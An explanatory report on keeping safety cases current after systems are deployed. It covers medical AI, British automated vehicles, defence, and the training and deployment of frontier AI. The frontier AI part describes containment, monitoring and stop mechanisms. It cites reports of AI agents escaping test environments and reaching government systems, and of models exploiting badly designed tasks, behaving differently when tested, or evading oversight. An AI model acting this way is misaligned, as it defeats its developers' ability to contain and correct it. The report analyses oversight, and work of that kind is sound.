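The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the three parts that the FDA expects in a plan. The last column of the table shows what the maker of the hospital's drug-dosing assistant might write.

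| Part | What the maker sets out | For the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | What will change, and within what limits | Retrain the model every three months on recent records of adult patients, for the same drugs |
| Methodology | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | Release a new version only if it makes no errors on 30,000 past doses that pharmacists have checked |
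| Impact assessment | What the changes could do to patients | Retraining could worsen doses for people with rare conditions, so the maker tests their records separately |

Under this plan, the maker could release a retrained model on the day it passed the tests. If the maker wanted the assistant to set doses for newborn babies, it would have to apply again.

The FDA judges the tests before the maker runs them. The tests can go out of date, because a set of patient records from 2026 may not represent the patients of 2030. A good plan would therefore specify how the maker will replace old records, as well as what score a new version needs.

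A model's performance can change without an update. Lee, Choi and colleagues cite models that became less accurate over time at predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Suppose such a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, so about 20 should suffer the injury. If the hospital improves its care and only 12 do, the model's risk estimates are now too high, although nobody has changed the model. A small adjustment may correct this, but developers can struggle to tell whether it counts as maintenance or as a change that needs review.

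Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* that change control plans handle planned updates better than this kind of drift. They want makers to monitor drift against limits set in advance, as with safety performance indicators. Hospitals have to supply much of the data, so the approach will probably work best in those with good records and staff to analyse them. A small clinic might not notice that the model had drifted.

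#### The European approach

European Union rules give makers less room to agree changes in advance. Before selling most medical AI, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. A significant change can require another assessment. The EU's AI Act also classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. It permits modifications, but Lee, Choi and colleagues call the process comparatively rigid, with extra documentation and possibly a reassessment.

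European makers must also keep collecting evidence after the sale, under a surveillance plan that covers methods, data sources and triggers. Notified bodies carry out unannounced audits. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU's device rules with 76 standards and guidance documents and found gaps, including in the continuous validation of adaptive algorithms. A maker may therefore know that it must keep checking its model but not which checks would satisfy an auditor.

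The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expands makers' duties to update their products, and courts can presume that a product was defective if the maker's records are inadequate. A maker may therefore be liable for failing to fix a model quickly, even though the approval rules slow down the fix.

If an update would prevent five wrong doses a month and reassessment takes six months, patients receive 30 wrong doses that the maker knew how to prevent. But the assessor might stop an update that makes dosing worse, whereas an American maker with an authorised plan relies on its own tests and on monitoring to catch such an update. The better arrangement depends on how often updates go wrong and how quickly hospitals notice. Lee, Choi and colleagues compare legal systems, not patients' results, so their work doesn't show which arrangement is better. They recommend combining the two approaches,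 with a shared list of permitted changes that separates recalibration, retraining and a new model architecture. Each type would have its own requirements for testing and for notifying the regulator.

#### Outcomes that arrive late

A maker often waits months to learn whether a prediction was right, a delay that Lee, Choi and colleagues call "ground truth lag". They conclude that reassessment must happen in stages, and they use "continuous" oversight to mean repeated checks with defined triggers.

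Suppose a model predicts whether a patient's kidneys will fail within a year, and its maker releases a new version every three months. Version 1 assesses its last patients three months after its release, so their year ends at month 15, when version 6 comes out. The maker could not follow a plan that requires each version to be validated on real outcomes before the next one is released.

The maker could test version 6 on the records of patients whose outcomes it already knows, but those patients entered the hospital at least a year ago, and care may have changed since. It could use a leading indicator, such as a blood test after one month. It could also update the model less often, since new data alone doesn't justify a release every three months when the model's mistakes take a year to appear.

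Checking the predictions is harder because doctors act on them. If a warning leads them to change a patient's treatment and the kidneys recover, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. The maker therefore needs to record what the doctors did as well as what happened to the patient.

### Vehicles: watching them in use

Great Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) sets out how it should work. The Vehicle Certification Agency first checks that a vehicle meets technical standards, then decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard throughout its life. Journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle also need a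 licensed operator.

Much of this scheme does not operate yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a law firm's summary, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. The safety threshold is also still a proposal. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, suggests that vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It describes this standard in terms of behaviour that an examiner can test before a vehicle has a crash record, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

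#### What a company would report at once

The most detailed plan for reporting predates the Act. Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, wrote it for the Department for Transport with driverless pods and shuttles in mind, at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour. It is advice and has no legal force. They would have a manufacturer report two kinds of event immediately:

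- a collision that someone has reported to the police, even if it damaged only property;
- evidence that the vehicle's safety case, or the operator's safety case for a particular service, is no longer valid.

Most other data, including the measurements named in the safety case, would go into periodic reports, perhaps every six months. When the manufacturer reports an individual event, it would also explain how the event relates to the safety case, including whether the case listed the hazard, whether the manufacturer had accepted the risk without doing anything to reduce it, and whether any of the precautions limited the harm.

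Suppose a shuttle's safety case claims that the shuttle detects cyclists 40 metres away at any time of day, but monitoring shows that on unlit roads it often detects them only when they are 15 metres away. The manufacturer would have to tell the regulator at once, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the 2024 Act, the regulator could suspend or withdraw the authorisation, or change it to exclude unlit roads. It could also fine the manufacturer, or order it to fix the fault or provide redress to people who suffered a loss. The department intends to try advice and warnings first where appropriate.

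Perren and colleagues would choose the sanction based on how likely the event is to happen again and how bad the worst result could be. A shuttle that detects cyclists late might then face tighter restrictions than one that dented a parked car in a freak accident.

#### Who decides that the safety case has failed?

Perren and colleagues leave that judgement largely to the manufacturer, because the people who can interpret the data mostly work for developers. The regulator would audit the manufacturer's procedures. This creates a loophole, since a manufacturer that takes four months to conclude that its argument has failed can report the failure "immediately" after four months. A stricter rule would start the reporting period when a safety performance indicator crosses its limit and let the manufacturer send its explanation later.

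Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it withholds safety information it has to provide, or gives false information. The offence is more serious if the information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Punishment can also make people less willing to report problems. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority promises not to take action over unintentional breaches that it learns about only through its reporting scheme, except in cases of gross negligence. Perren and colleagues acknowledge that using the same reports to prevent accidents and to impose sanctions creates a conflict. They suggest treating a prompt, voluntary report as a reason for leniency. That seems sensible for an honest mistake, but a regulator must still be able to restrict a dangerous vehicle even if its manufacturer reported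 the fault promptly.

The investigation into the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 showed how much the regulator's access to data matters. The car's data showed that it had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, misclassified her as a vehicle and failed to predict her path, although dashcam footage had made the crash look unavoidable. The investigators published their final report 20 months after the crash. Perren and colleagues therefore want vehicles to store their internal model of the surroundings so that investigators can reconstruct events faster.

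Several manufacturers may buy the same driving software, so a fault in one fleet can be present in others. Perren and colleagues recommend letting the regulator restrict every affected fleet. They also warn that a company could set up a separate legal entity for each service to limit its exposure to sanctions.

The government has not yet decided when a software update should require a new authorisation, and sought views on this in the 2025 consultation. An update may correct late braking without changing where the vehicle may drive, or it may allow the vehicle to drive in another city. One option is to follow the American plans for medical devices and agree in advance which types of correction a manufacturer may make and which tests each correction must pass.

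### Safety cases in UN and American vehicle rules

A United Nations forum voted in June 2026 for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It would require manufacturers to have a safety case and to monitor their vehicles in service. Their safety management systems would undergo audits and cover the driving system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026).

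After the vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July. It will become a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A country that objects would not have to apply it.

American lawmakers have proposed requiring safety cases for automated trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the BUILD America 250 Act, still a bill when it wrote, would create the first federal framework for automated commercial trucks travelling between states. A manufacturer would have to argue, with evidence, that a truck with an automated driving system is at least as safe as one without. UL Standards & Engagement recommends UL 4600, which it publishes, for this purpose and names Gatik, a delivery company, as a firm that already uses the standard.

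The bill would require a comparative claim, which can become false without any change to the truck. Suppose ordinary trucks have 100 crashes over some distance and an automated truck has 90. If better automatic brakes reduce the figure for ordinary trucks to 80, the automated truck no longer passes. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the manufacturer must keep up with ordinary trucks as they improve or only match those on the road at the time of approval. The stricter rule gives road users the benefit of new technology, but it could force a manufacturer to withdraw trucks that are as safe as when they were approved.

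### Defence: a safety case for the whole life of the equipment

The British Ministry of Defence buys and operates equipment, and bodies within the ministry also regulate much of its safety. The ministry's policy clause *Safety Cases* (2023) requires the teams that deliver equipment to establish a safety case and maintain it throughout the equipment's life.

For large or complex systems, the teams must also use the Safety Case Maturity Tool (SCMT) to assess how broad the safety case is and whether it covers what it should. The Ministry of Defence made the tool compulsory because of a risk that safety cases had missed reasonably foreseeable causes of death or serious injury (*Mandating the Use of SCMT*, 2023). Under the ministry's *Mandating of updated SCMT* (2025), teams use the tool during regular reviews and send the findings to a central dashboard. They use it to find gaps and then decide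 how to close them, but they do not have to rewrite existing safety cases to match it.

A safety case can cover every hazard and still be wrong about one of them. Adding a section on allergic reactions to the insulin pump's safety case would improve the case's coverage, but only evidence about the pump's materials could show that the risk was low. A high maturity score is therefore a poor substitute for checking the claims against operating data.

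Military aviation rules come closer to that check. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority after a Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006. The authority's *MAA RI 2022/05* (2022) refers to yearly assurance of the "live" safety case for each type of aircraft by an Operating Duty Holder, a named person responsible for managing the risk to life. Its draft rule from December 2025, *NPA 25/48*, would also require duty holders to have a strategy for using safety data to check routinely that the claims in the safety case still hold.

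Making one named person responsible for keeping the safety case current makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is doing it. But that person also has to keep aircraft available, and outsiders have limited means to check their work. The Ministry of Defence stopped updating its public safety website in September 2025 and moved the material to another system.

### The three fields compared

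The table separates American and European medical rules because they treat updates very differently. The vehicle entries combine the 2024 Act with the proposals for implementing it.

| | US medical devices | EU medical devices | British automated vehicles | British defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an update or review | A planned change, or a problem in monitoring | A significant change, an incident or surveillance results | An incident, a traffic offence or evidence against the safety case | A regular review |
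| Who must approve a change | The FDA approves the plan once, and the maker tests each change | A notified body, for significant changes | Undecided for software updates | The ministry's own chain of responsibility, including duty holders for aircraft |
| How fast | As soon as a planned change passes its tests | After any reassessment | Immediate reports of serious events, periodic reports of the rest | Yearly assurance for aircraft |
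| Who can withdraw permission | The FDA | The notified body or national authorities | The regulator, which can also restrict or suspend it | The ministry, which can ground its own aircraft |

The power to restrict use may matter more than the power to withdraw permission. If a regulator can only ban a shuttle or leave it alone, it may wait for strong evidence, because a ban would strand every passenger. If it can also bar the shuttle from unlit roads, it can act on the first signs that the shuttle is slow to detect cyclists in the dark.

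A fixed review schedule suits equipment that changes slowly. If a supplier replaced a model every month, an annual review would cover only one of the year's twelve versions. The owner of such a system needs each change to trigger a review, and can use the annual review to look for slow trends.

### What depends on a fixed use and a known operator

A predetermined change control plan works only if the maker can list in advance what a new version must do well. Pharmacists can write that list for a system that sets doses of a few drugs for adults. But a general-purpose chatbot might pass every dosing test and still give dangerous advice about surgery, which nobody included in the plan.

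The use of a product can also change gradually. Lee, Choi and colleagues describe "category drift", in which a wellness or administrative tool becomes a medical one as people start to rely on it for diagnosis or treatment. South Korea's regulator classifies products as medical devices based on their function and intended use. In 2020 it approved Samsung's blood pressure app as a medical device without treating the whole mobile platform as one. This approach works when the maker announces the new function. If patients start asking a general chatbot how much insulin to take, its use changes without any application to the regulator or software update.

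The British vehicle scheme relies on engineers being able to stop a car from driving itself outside the streets and weather it is authorised for. The scheme also compares the car with a careful and competent driver, which requires a defined task that people already perform. A product with thousands of uses has no single record of human performance to compare it with, although its owner could still make the comparison for one use at a time.

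Reporting and suspension depend more on who runs the system than on what it is used for. A company that runs its own fleet can collect data from every vehicle and stop them all within hours. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download may never learn about a failure, and a regulator that withdraws permission can't retrieve the copies. Even when a hospital rents a model, the information is split between the supplier, which knows when the model changed, and the hospital, which knows which patients came to harm.

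A regulator could require a company that runs a general-purpose system on its own computers to report when the system's safety argument has failed, and to name a senior person to answer for the safety case. Both duties need a responsible company with access to the evidence, but they don't need a narrow product, so they could apply even if nobody could list all of the system's uses.

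## How do frontier AI developers and their regulators keep safety arguments current?

Frontier AI developers took an interest in safety cases before any law required them to revise a safety argument. When Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and four had done so. A safety framework is a company's general policy for managing the risks of its most capable models, while a safety case concerns a single system. Buhl and colleagues wanted a safety case to show that the developer had followed its framework and to explain why following it makes the system safe enough, for instance why a model just below a capability threshold isn't dangerous.

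They mainly had release decisions in mind. The developer would write the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company would examine it, and the board or a regulator would read it before deciding. But they also noted that system owners in some other fields start the safety case before development and revise it throughout the system's life. The expiry condition in their sample case also covers further training, measured by computing power. That trigger is easy to check but crude, because a short period of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A developer would therefore also need triggers based on test results.

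METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three early company policies, found that developers typically planned to evaluate a model during training and both before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting work if their safeguards proved insufficient. Repeated testing keeps a safety argument current only if someone also works out which claims the new results support or undermine.

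### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to models still in training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet argue for safety as rigorously as the aviation and nuclear power industries do, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

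A safety argument that starts at release would come too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm before any customer has used it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

The documentation has to cover how the developer trains, contains and monitors the model, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines. The last column of the table gives examples of findings that would reopen each part of the argument.

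| Part | What the developer argues | What would reopen the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The run is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave | The model gets high scores by exploiting badly designed tasks, or acts differently when it recognises a test |
| Containment | The model can't get out of its restricted environment | Someone finds a security flaw in that environment |
| Monitoring | Staff will learn of known kinds of misbehaviour in time to act | Alerts go unanswered, or staff discover an incident that the monitors missed |

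#### The dissent report and the vetoes

Once the training team has written its argument, another employee writes a "dissent report" that points out flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The report has much the same purpose as the opposing risk case that a patients' association might write about a hospital's dosing assistant, but its author has access to the data, which is a large advantage over the association. The author also works for the company that wants the model. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by letting someone outside the training team's chain of command choose the author.

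Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run alone. Suppose the case has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a one in five chance of noticing it. If one veto is enough, there is about a 49% chance that somebody stops the run. If two of the three had to object, the chance would be about 10%. These figures are only right if the reviewers are independent. In practice they read the same documents and face the same commercial pressure, so they may well miss the same flaw.

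OpenAI also wants the senior leader in charge of a run to be directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants this to count in performance reviews. If the company rewards leaders for runs without incidents, they have a reason to look for problems early, but also a reason to argue that a borderline event wasn't an incident.

#### When a run has to stop

The guidelines set a deadline for acknowledging the monitors' most urgent alerts. If nobody does so in time, the training run pauses automatically. In most organisations, someone has to decide to stop the work, but under this rule the run pauses even if an alert arrives overnight or at a weekend and nobody sees it.

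A company can still weaken the rule without breaking it. If a run lasts 60 days and produces five urgent alerts a day, and staff miss the deadline for 1 in 100, the run will pause about three times. To avoid these pauses, the company could hire more people, or it could classify fewer alerts as urgent, which costs nothing. Staff could also acknowledge alerts on time without investigating them. An auditor would want to see how the company's definition of "urgent" has changed, and how long staff take to reach a conclusion after acknowledging an alert.

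OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as a new problem could invalidate the safety case. This adds a pausing procedure to the York method. Suppose three runs use the same software to keep models contained, and a security team finds a flaw in it. The containment claim is in doubt for all three, even if only one has shown signs of trouble. To stop the right runs quickly, the company needs an up-to-date list of which runs depend on which software.

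Before restarting them, engineers would have to repair the flaw and check whether a model had already used it, since the flaw was there before anyone found it. OpenAI's guidelines help with this check by requiring records of the models' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. If the records show that a model got out, the engineers also have to reconsider the claims about training, since the model may have learned that getting out is rewarded.

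A strict rule for pausing is easier to defend in training than in use, because nobody yet depends on an unfinished model. When a hospital withdraws its dosing assistant, some patients may get worse care that day, whereas a pause in training mainly burdens the developer. A six-day pause makes a 60-day run 10% longer. That delay matters a lot to a company racing its competitors, which is a reason to doubt that it will always apply a voluntary rule.

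#### After an incident

For serious cases of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions), the guidelines call for experiments to find the cause, such as removing one element of training at a time to see whether the behaviour disappears. Employees get regular updates and can request the original records. The guidelines also call for OpenAI to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and to publish the findings and the changes it has made once the investigation ends.

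Publishing incidents could help other developers, because one company's incident may refute an assumption in another's safety case. If OpenAI found that a common way of scoring tasks had taught a model to cheat, a rival that scores tasks the same way should review its safety case. The rival could start that review much sooner if OpenAI published a warning before finishing its investigation.

According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks. Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's safety and security committee, should see the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. All of this remains voluntary, so OpenAI can change the guidelines or decide that a particular run doesn't need them.

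### Different safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for the whole life of a model, which it divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies on containing models. When employees start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by customers, on a much larger scale.

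A move from one stage to the next therefore changes the safety argument even if the model stays the same. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. During training, the safety argument can rest largely on the claim that the model has no connection. That claim becomes false once an employee asks the model to search the web, and the developer then has to rely on claims about what the model will do with the connection.

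The same report says that, in research, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Operating data could refute this figure, and the company could test it with regular drills. If 30 drills all met the limit, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that at most about 1 stop in 10 takes longer. That is weak support for an emergency measure, so a developer should aim for several hundred drills. The figure also excludes the time staff take to notice a problem and agree to stop the model. If that takes 20 minutes, the model could continue producing output for up to 20 minutes and 35 seconds after the problem starts.

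OpenAI had already committed in 2025 to reassess its safeguards for released models if new evidence emerged. It said then that it could improve models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. Specialists would still carry out slower, deeper examinations to check that the automated tests measured the right things. This division of labour is sensible if the deeper examinations happen often enough to catch changes that the automated tests were not designed to find.

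### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety and legal researchers at the University of York, note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. The two companies have approached updating differently.

Anthropic updates its safety arguments largely on a schedule. When it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it also has to explain how that model changes the analysis. Anthropic published the August 2026 report, which METR reviewed in part, under this policy.

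A single report on all of a company's models can show risks that arise from using them together, and outsiders know roughly when to expect the next one. But METR's review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. If the next report came out in February and covered models up to January, a model finished in August could be in use for about six months before a full report discussed it. The rule about more capable models shortens that gap for public releases, as long as the company fairly judges whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

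Google DeepMind ties its safety cases to particular models. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a critical capability level. After release, the company would update the case by making further attempts to break the safeguards and by revising its threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how). This makes it clear where each change belongs in the argument. However, the rule requires no safety case for a model judged to be below every critical level, and that judgement may turn out to be wrong.

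### What the law requires

Two laws now require some of these practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them.

#### California

SB 53 applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. They must also publish a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they have told the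 state about, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

None of this amounts to a living safety case. The yearly review covers the company's general policy, and each model's report describes the position at release. The law doesn't require the developer to update that report when someone finds a new way past the safeguards. It also leaves the developer to choose its own thresholds.

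California's law makes promises in a published framework binding in a way that promises in a blog post usually aren't, since the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This may tempt a company to keep its framework vague and put its more ambitious practices elsewhere. When OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties in May 2026, it explained that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two makes it easier for outsiders to see what the law requires, but it also makes it easier for the company to abandon its voluntary practices.

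#### The European Union

The European code comes much closer to a living safety case. A developer that signs it prepares a "model report" for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and name some of the defeaters, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

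The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Further training, access to new tools, a new kind of use or a serious incident can do this. If the developer causes the change itself, it must finish the update before making the changed model available. For other changes, it must update the report within a reasonable time.

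A developer also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's version of this commitment is to reassess at least every six months whether its reports need an update. The company also assesses its whole framework at least once a year.

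The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine those that don't. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did when the code came out, must still comply with the Act and show it another way.

The table compares how the rules respond to the same events. OpenAI's practices in the last column are voluntary.

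| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | OpenAI's own commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gives a released model a new tool | A new report if this makes it a substantially modified model | An updated report before the change goes live, if the tool undermines the justification | Reassess the safeguards if there is new evidence |
| Outsiders find a way past an unchanged model's safeguards | No new report for this alone | An updated report within a reasonable time, if the discovery undermines the justification | Reassess the safeguards |
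| A security flaw turns up where a model is training | No specific duty to pause | No specific duty to pause, but the developer may continue only if it judges the risk acceptable | Pause the affected runs |
| A serious incident occurs | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Investigate and publish the findings |

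The second row shows the biggest difference between the two legal regimes. A model's safeguards can fail without any change to the model, as when someone publishes a phrase that gets past the pump assistant's refusals. Only the European code has a trigger for this before harm occurs, but the developer decides whether the discovery is serious enough to undermine the justification. The British plan for driverless shuttles had the same weakness, and the same remedy would help here. The deadline for responding would start when a measurement crosses a limit set in advance.

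Both regimes cover in less detail the models that only the developer's own staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The voluntary guidelines on training are therefore most useful for internal models, where developers have the fewest legal duties and outsiders can see the least.

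#### Britain

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI, though its AI Security Institute is one of the leading bodies for testing it. The institute depends on developers' cooperation. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that relying on cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

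The committee found ten gaps. Several concern the parts of a safety case that a developer can't credibly supply alone:

- Nobody has defined acceptable harms and thresholds of risk for frontier AI.
- Developers don't have to provide safety evidence before release, and nobody independent has to verify their claims.
- Developers don't have to report incidents.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.

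The committee makes recommendations on each gap and suggests that Britain may need a combination of five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It also says that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. That would bring AI closer to Starr's division of labour between experts and society's decision-makers.

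Ministers can reject these recommendations. The list of gaps also has no separate entry for revising safety evidence after release. A law that filled every gap on the list could still let a developer write a careful safety case for release and then ignore it until an incident. Parliament could prevent this by copying the European trigger, so that a developer has to update its evidence whenever the justification for release no longer holds.

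British legislation would have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and that developers in China increasingly publish their models' weights (the numbers that define a trained model), which makes the models hard to control once released. A British regulator could require a company to update its safety case before selling a service in Britain, but it could do little about a copy of a model already on someone's computer.

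### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from other industries without adopting most of the practice behind it. Habli, one of the three, had earlier helped develop the BIG argument, which also criticised frontier safety cases as too narrow. The newer paper focuses on timing. Safety engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas frontier AI researchers mostly argue about whether a finished model is safe to release.

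A frontier safety case often rests on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Jet engine manufacturers test whether an engine survives a collision with a bird, but their safety argument also covers years of design decisions. Feakins and colleagues want frontier safety cases to include earlier decisions too, such as changing the training so that a model learns less about weapons. Before developing a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether it would perform better but make its reasoning harder for people to read.

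They also object to dividing the case into separate pieces, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect each other and a reviewer who sees only one piece may miss the connection. They disagree with other researchers' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that careful work by the people around a model matters more when the model is more capable and less understood.

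The criticism threatens the usual argument for adopting safety cases. Buhl and colleagues, like other early advocates, recommend them partly because nuclear power and aviation use them. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect the same benefit. Feakins and colleagues add that the narrow version has misled other AI researchers. One group read a 1997 British military standard as allowing testing to stop once a developer had presented a single convincing case, although military safety work continues until the equipment leaves service.

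Some of their complaints are weaker. They fault one published example for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without a written argument in between, but Adelard's notation makes that step optional. The problem with the example is its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, which is far too broad for a few tests to support. They also reject reviewing a risk case alongside a safety case, because British defence authorities considered risk cases and turned them down, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither reason shows that an opposing argument is useless as a check. OpenAI's dissent report will be a better test of the idea, if the company publishes enough of the results.

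The best reply to the main criticism is that AI developers can predict less about their products from the design than engineers can. An engineer can calculate how thick a fan blade must be to survive a bird strike, but nobody can work out from a list of training decisions how a frontier model will respond to a new request. OpenAI cites this kind of unplanned complexity as its reason for treating full safety cases as an aspiration. The safety argument for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than it would for an engine. Buhl and colleagues also said explicitly that release was only their main example and that developers might use safety cases for decisions during development. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the York paper, do start during training and name a person responsible for the result.

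This reply explains why tests matter so much for AI, but a developer can record how it made a model without being able to predict the model's behaviour. If a released model gives dangerous advice about chemicals, a developer whose safety case consists of test results learns only that its tests missed something. If it also recorded how it filtered the training data and why it thought the filter was good enough, it can check whether the filter failed and which of its other models relied on the same one.

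## Do living safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown by measurement that living safety cases make systems safer. No published study appears to compare accidents or injuries at organisations that keep a safety case up to date with those at similar organisations that don't. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), who develop safety case methods at the University of York, asked the simpler question of whether safety cases are worth their cost. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* they call the empirical evidence weak.

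Most of the evidence is indirect. Accident inquiries show in detail how a particular safety case failed, but they don't cover systems that operate safely. Case studies record what people did and thought, usually without a comparison group. Prototypes, such as tools that recheck evidence automatically, show that software can do part of the work of keeping a safety case current. Literature reviews bring all of this together, but they can't be stronger than the studies they include.

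Better evidence would be expensive to collect. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study of aircraft software in which some teams write a safety case, some keep only a detailed hazard log and others follow the usual certification standard. Researchers would compare software-related safety events over five years of operation. They doubt that a company would pay to assure the same system twice, and teams working on different systems are hard to compare, so they expect observing real projects to be more practical than running experiments.

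Evidence of effectiveness is also lacking elsewhere in safety engineering. Graydon and Holloway of NASA write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though aviation software has a good record. A company that dropped its safety case for lack of evidence would probably replace it with an equally unproven method.

### Before and after Piper Alpha

The nearest thing to an outcome study is *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, published in 1995 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE had begun requiring safety cases for oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The evaluation examined 13 installations whose safety cases gave the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Together, those risks amounted to an expected four deaths a year before the improvements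 and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70%.

The operators calculated these figures themselves, and nobody had yet counted the actual deaths. HSE argues that many of the errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. Errors that affect both figures equally do cancel out, but if an operator overestimates how well a new fire wall will work, only the second figure is too low. Three old platforms account for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons. HSE says that the regulations were probably not the only cause. The study looked at the introduction of safety cases, so it can't show what updating them adds.

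Counting deaths for a few years would not have shown whether the risk had fallen. If the four expected deaths a year all came from a disaster that kills 100 people, that disaster would happen about once in 25 years before the improvements and once in 84 years after them. The chance of a decade without one would be 67% at the old risk and 89% at the new one, so even a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence of an improvement.

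HSE's records of its own reviews are more persuasive, because they show that safety cases led to changes on the installations. By March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Companies responded with new or modified equipment, better hazard analysis and improved fire protection on escape routes. They might have made some of these changes anyway, but a reviewer who can refuse permission plausibly gives a company reason to look harder for problems.

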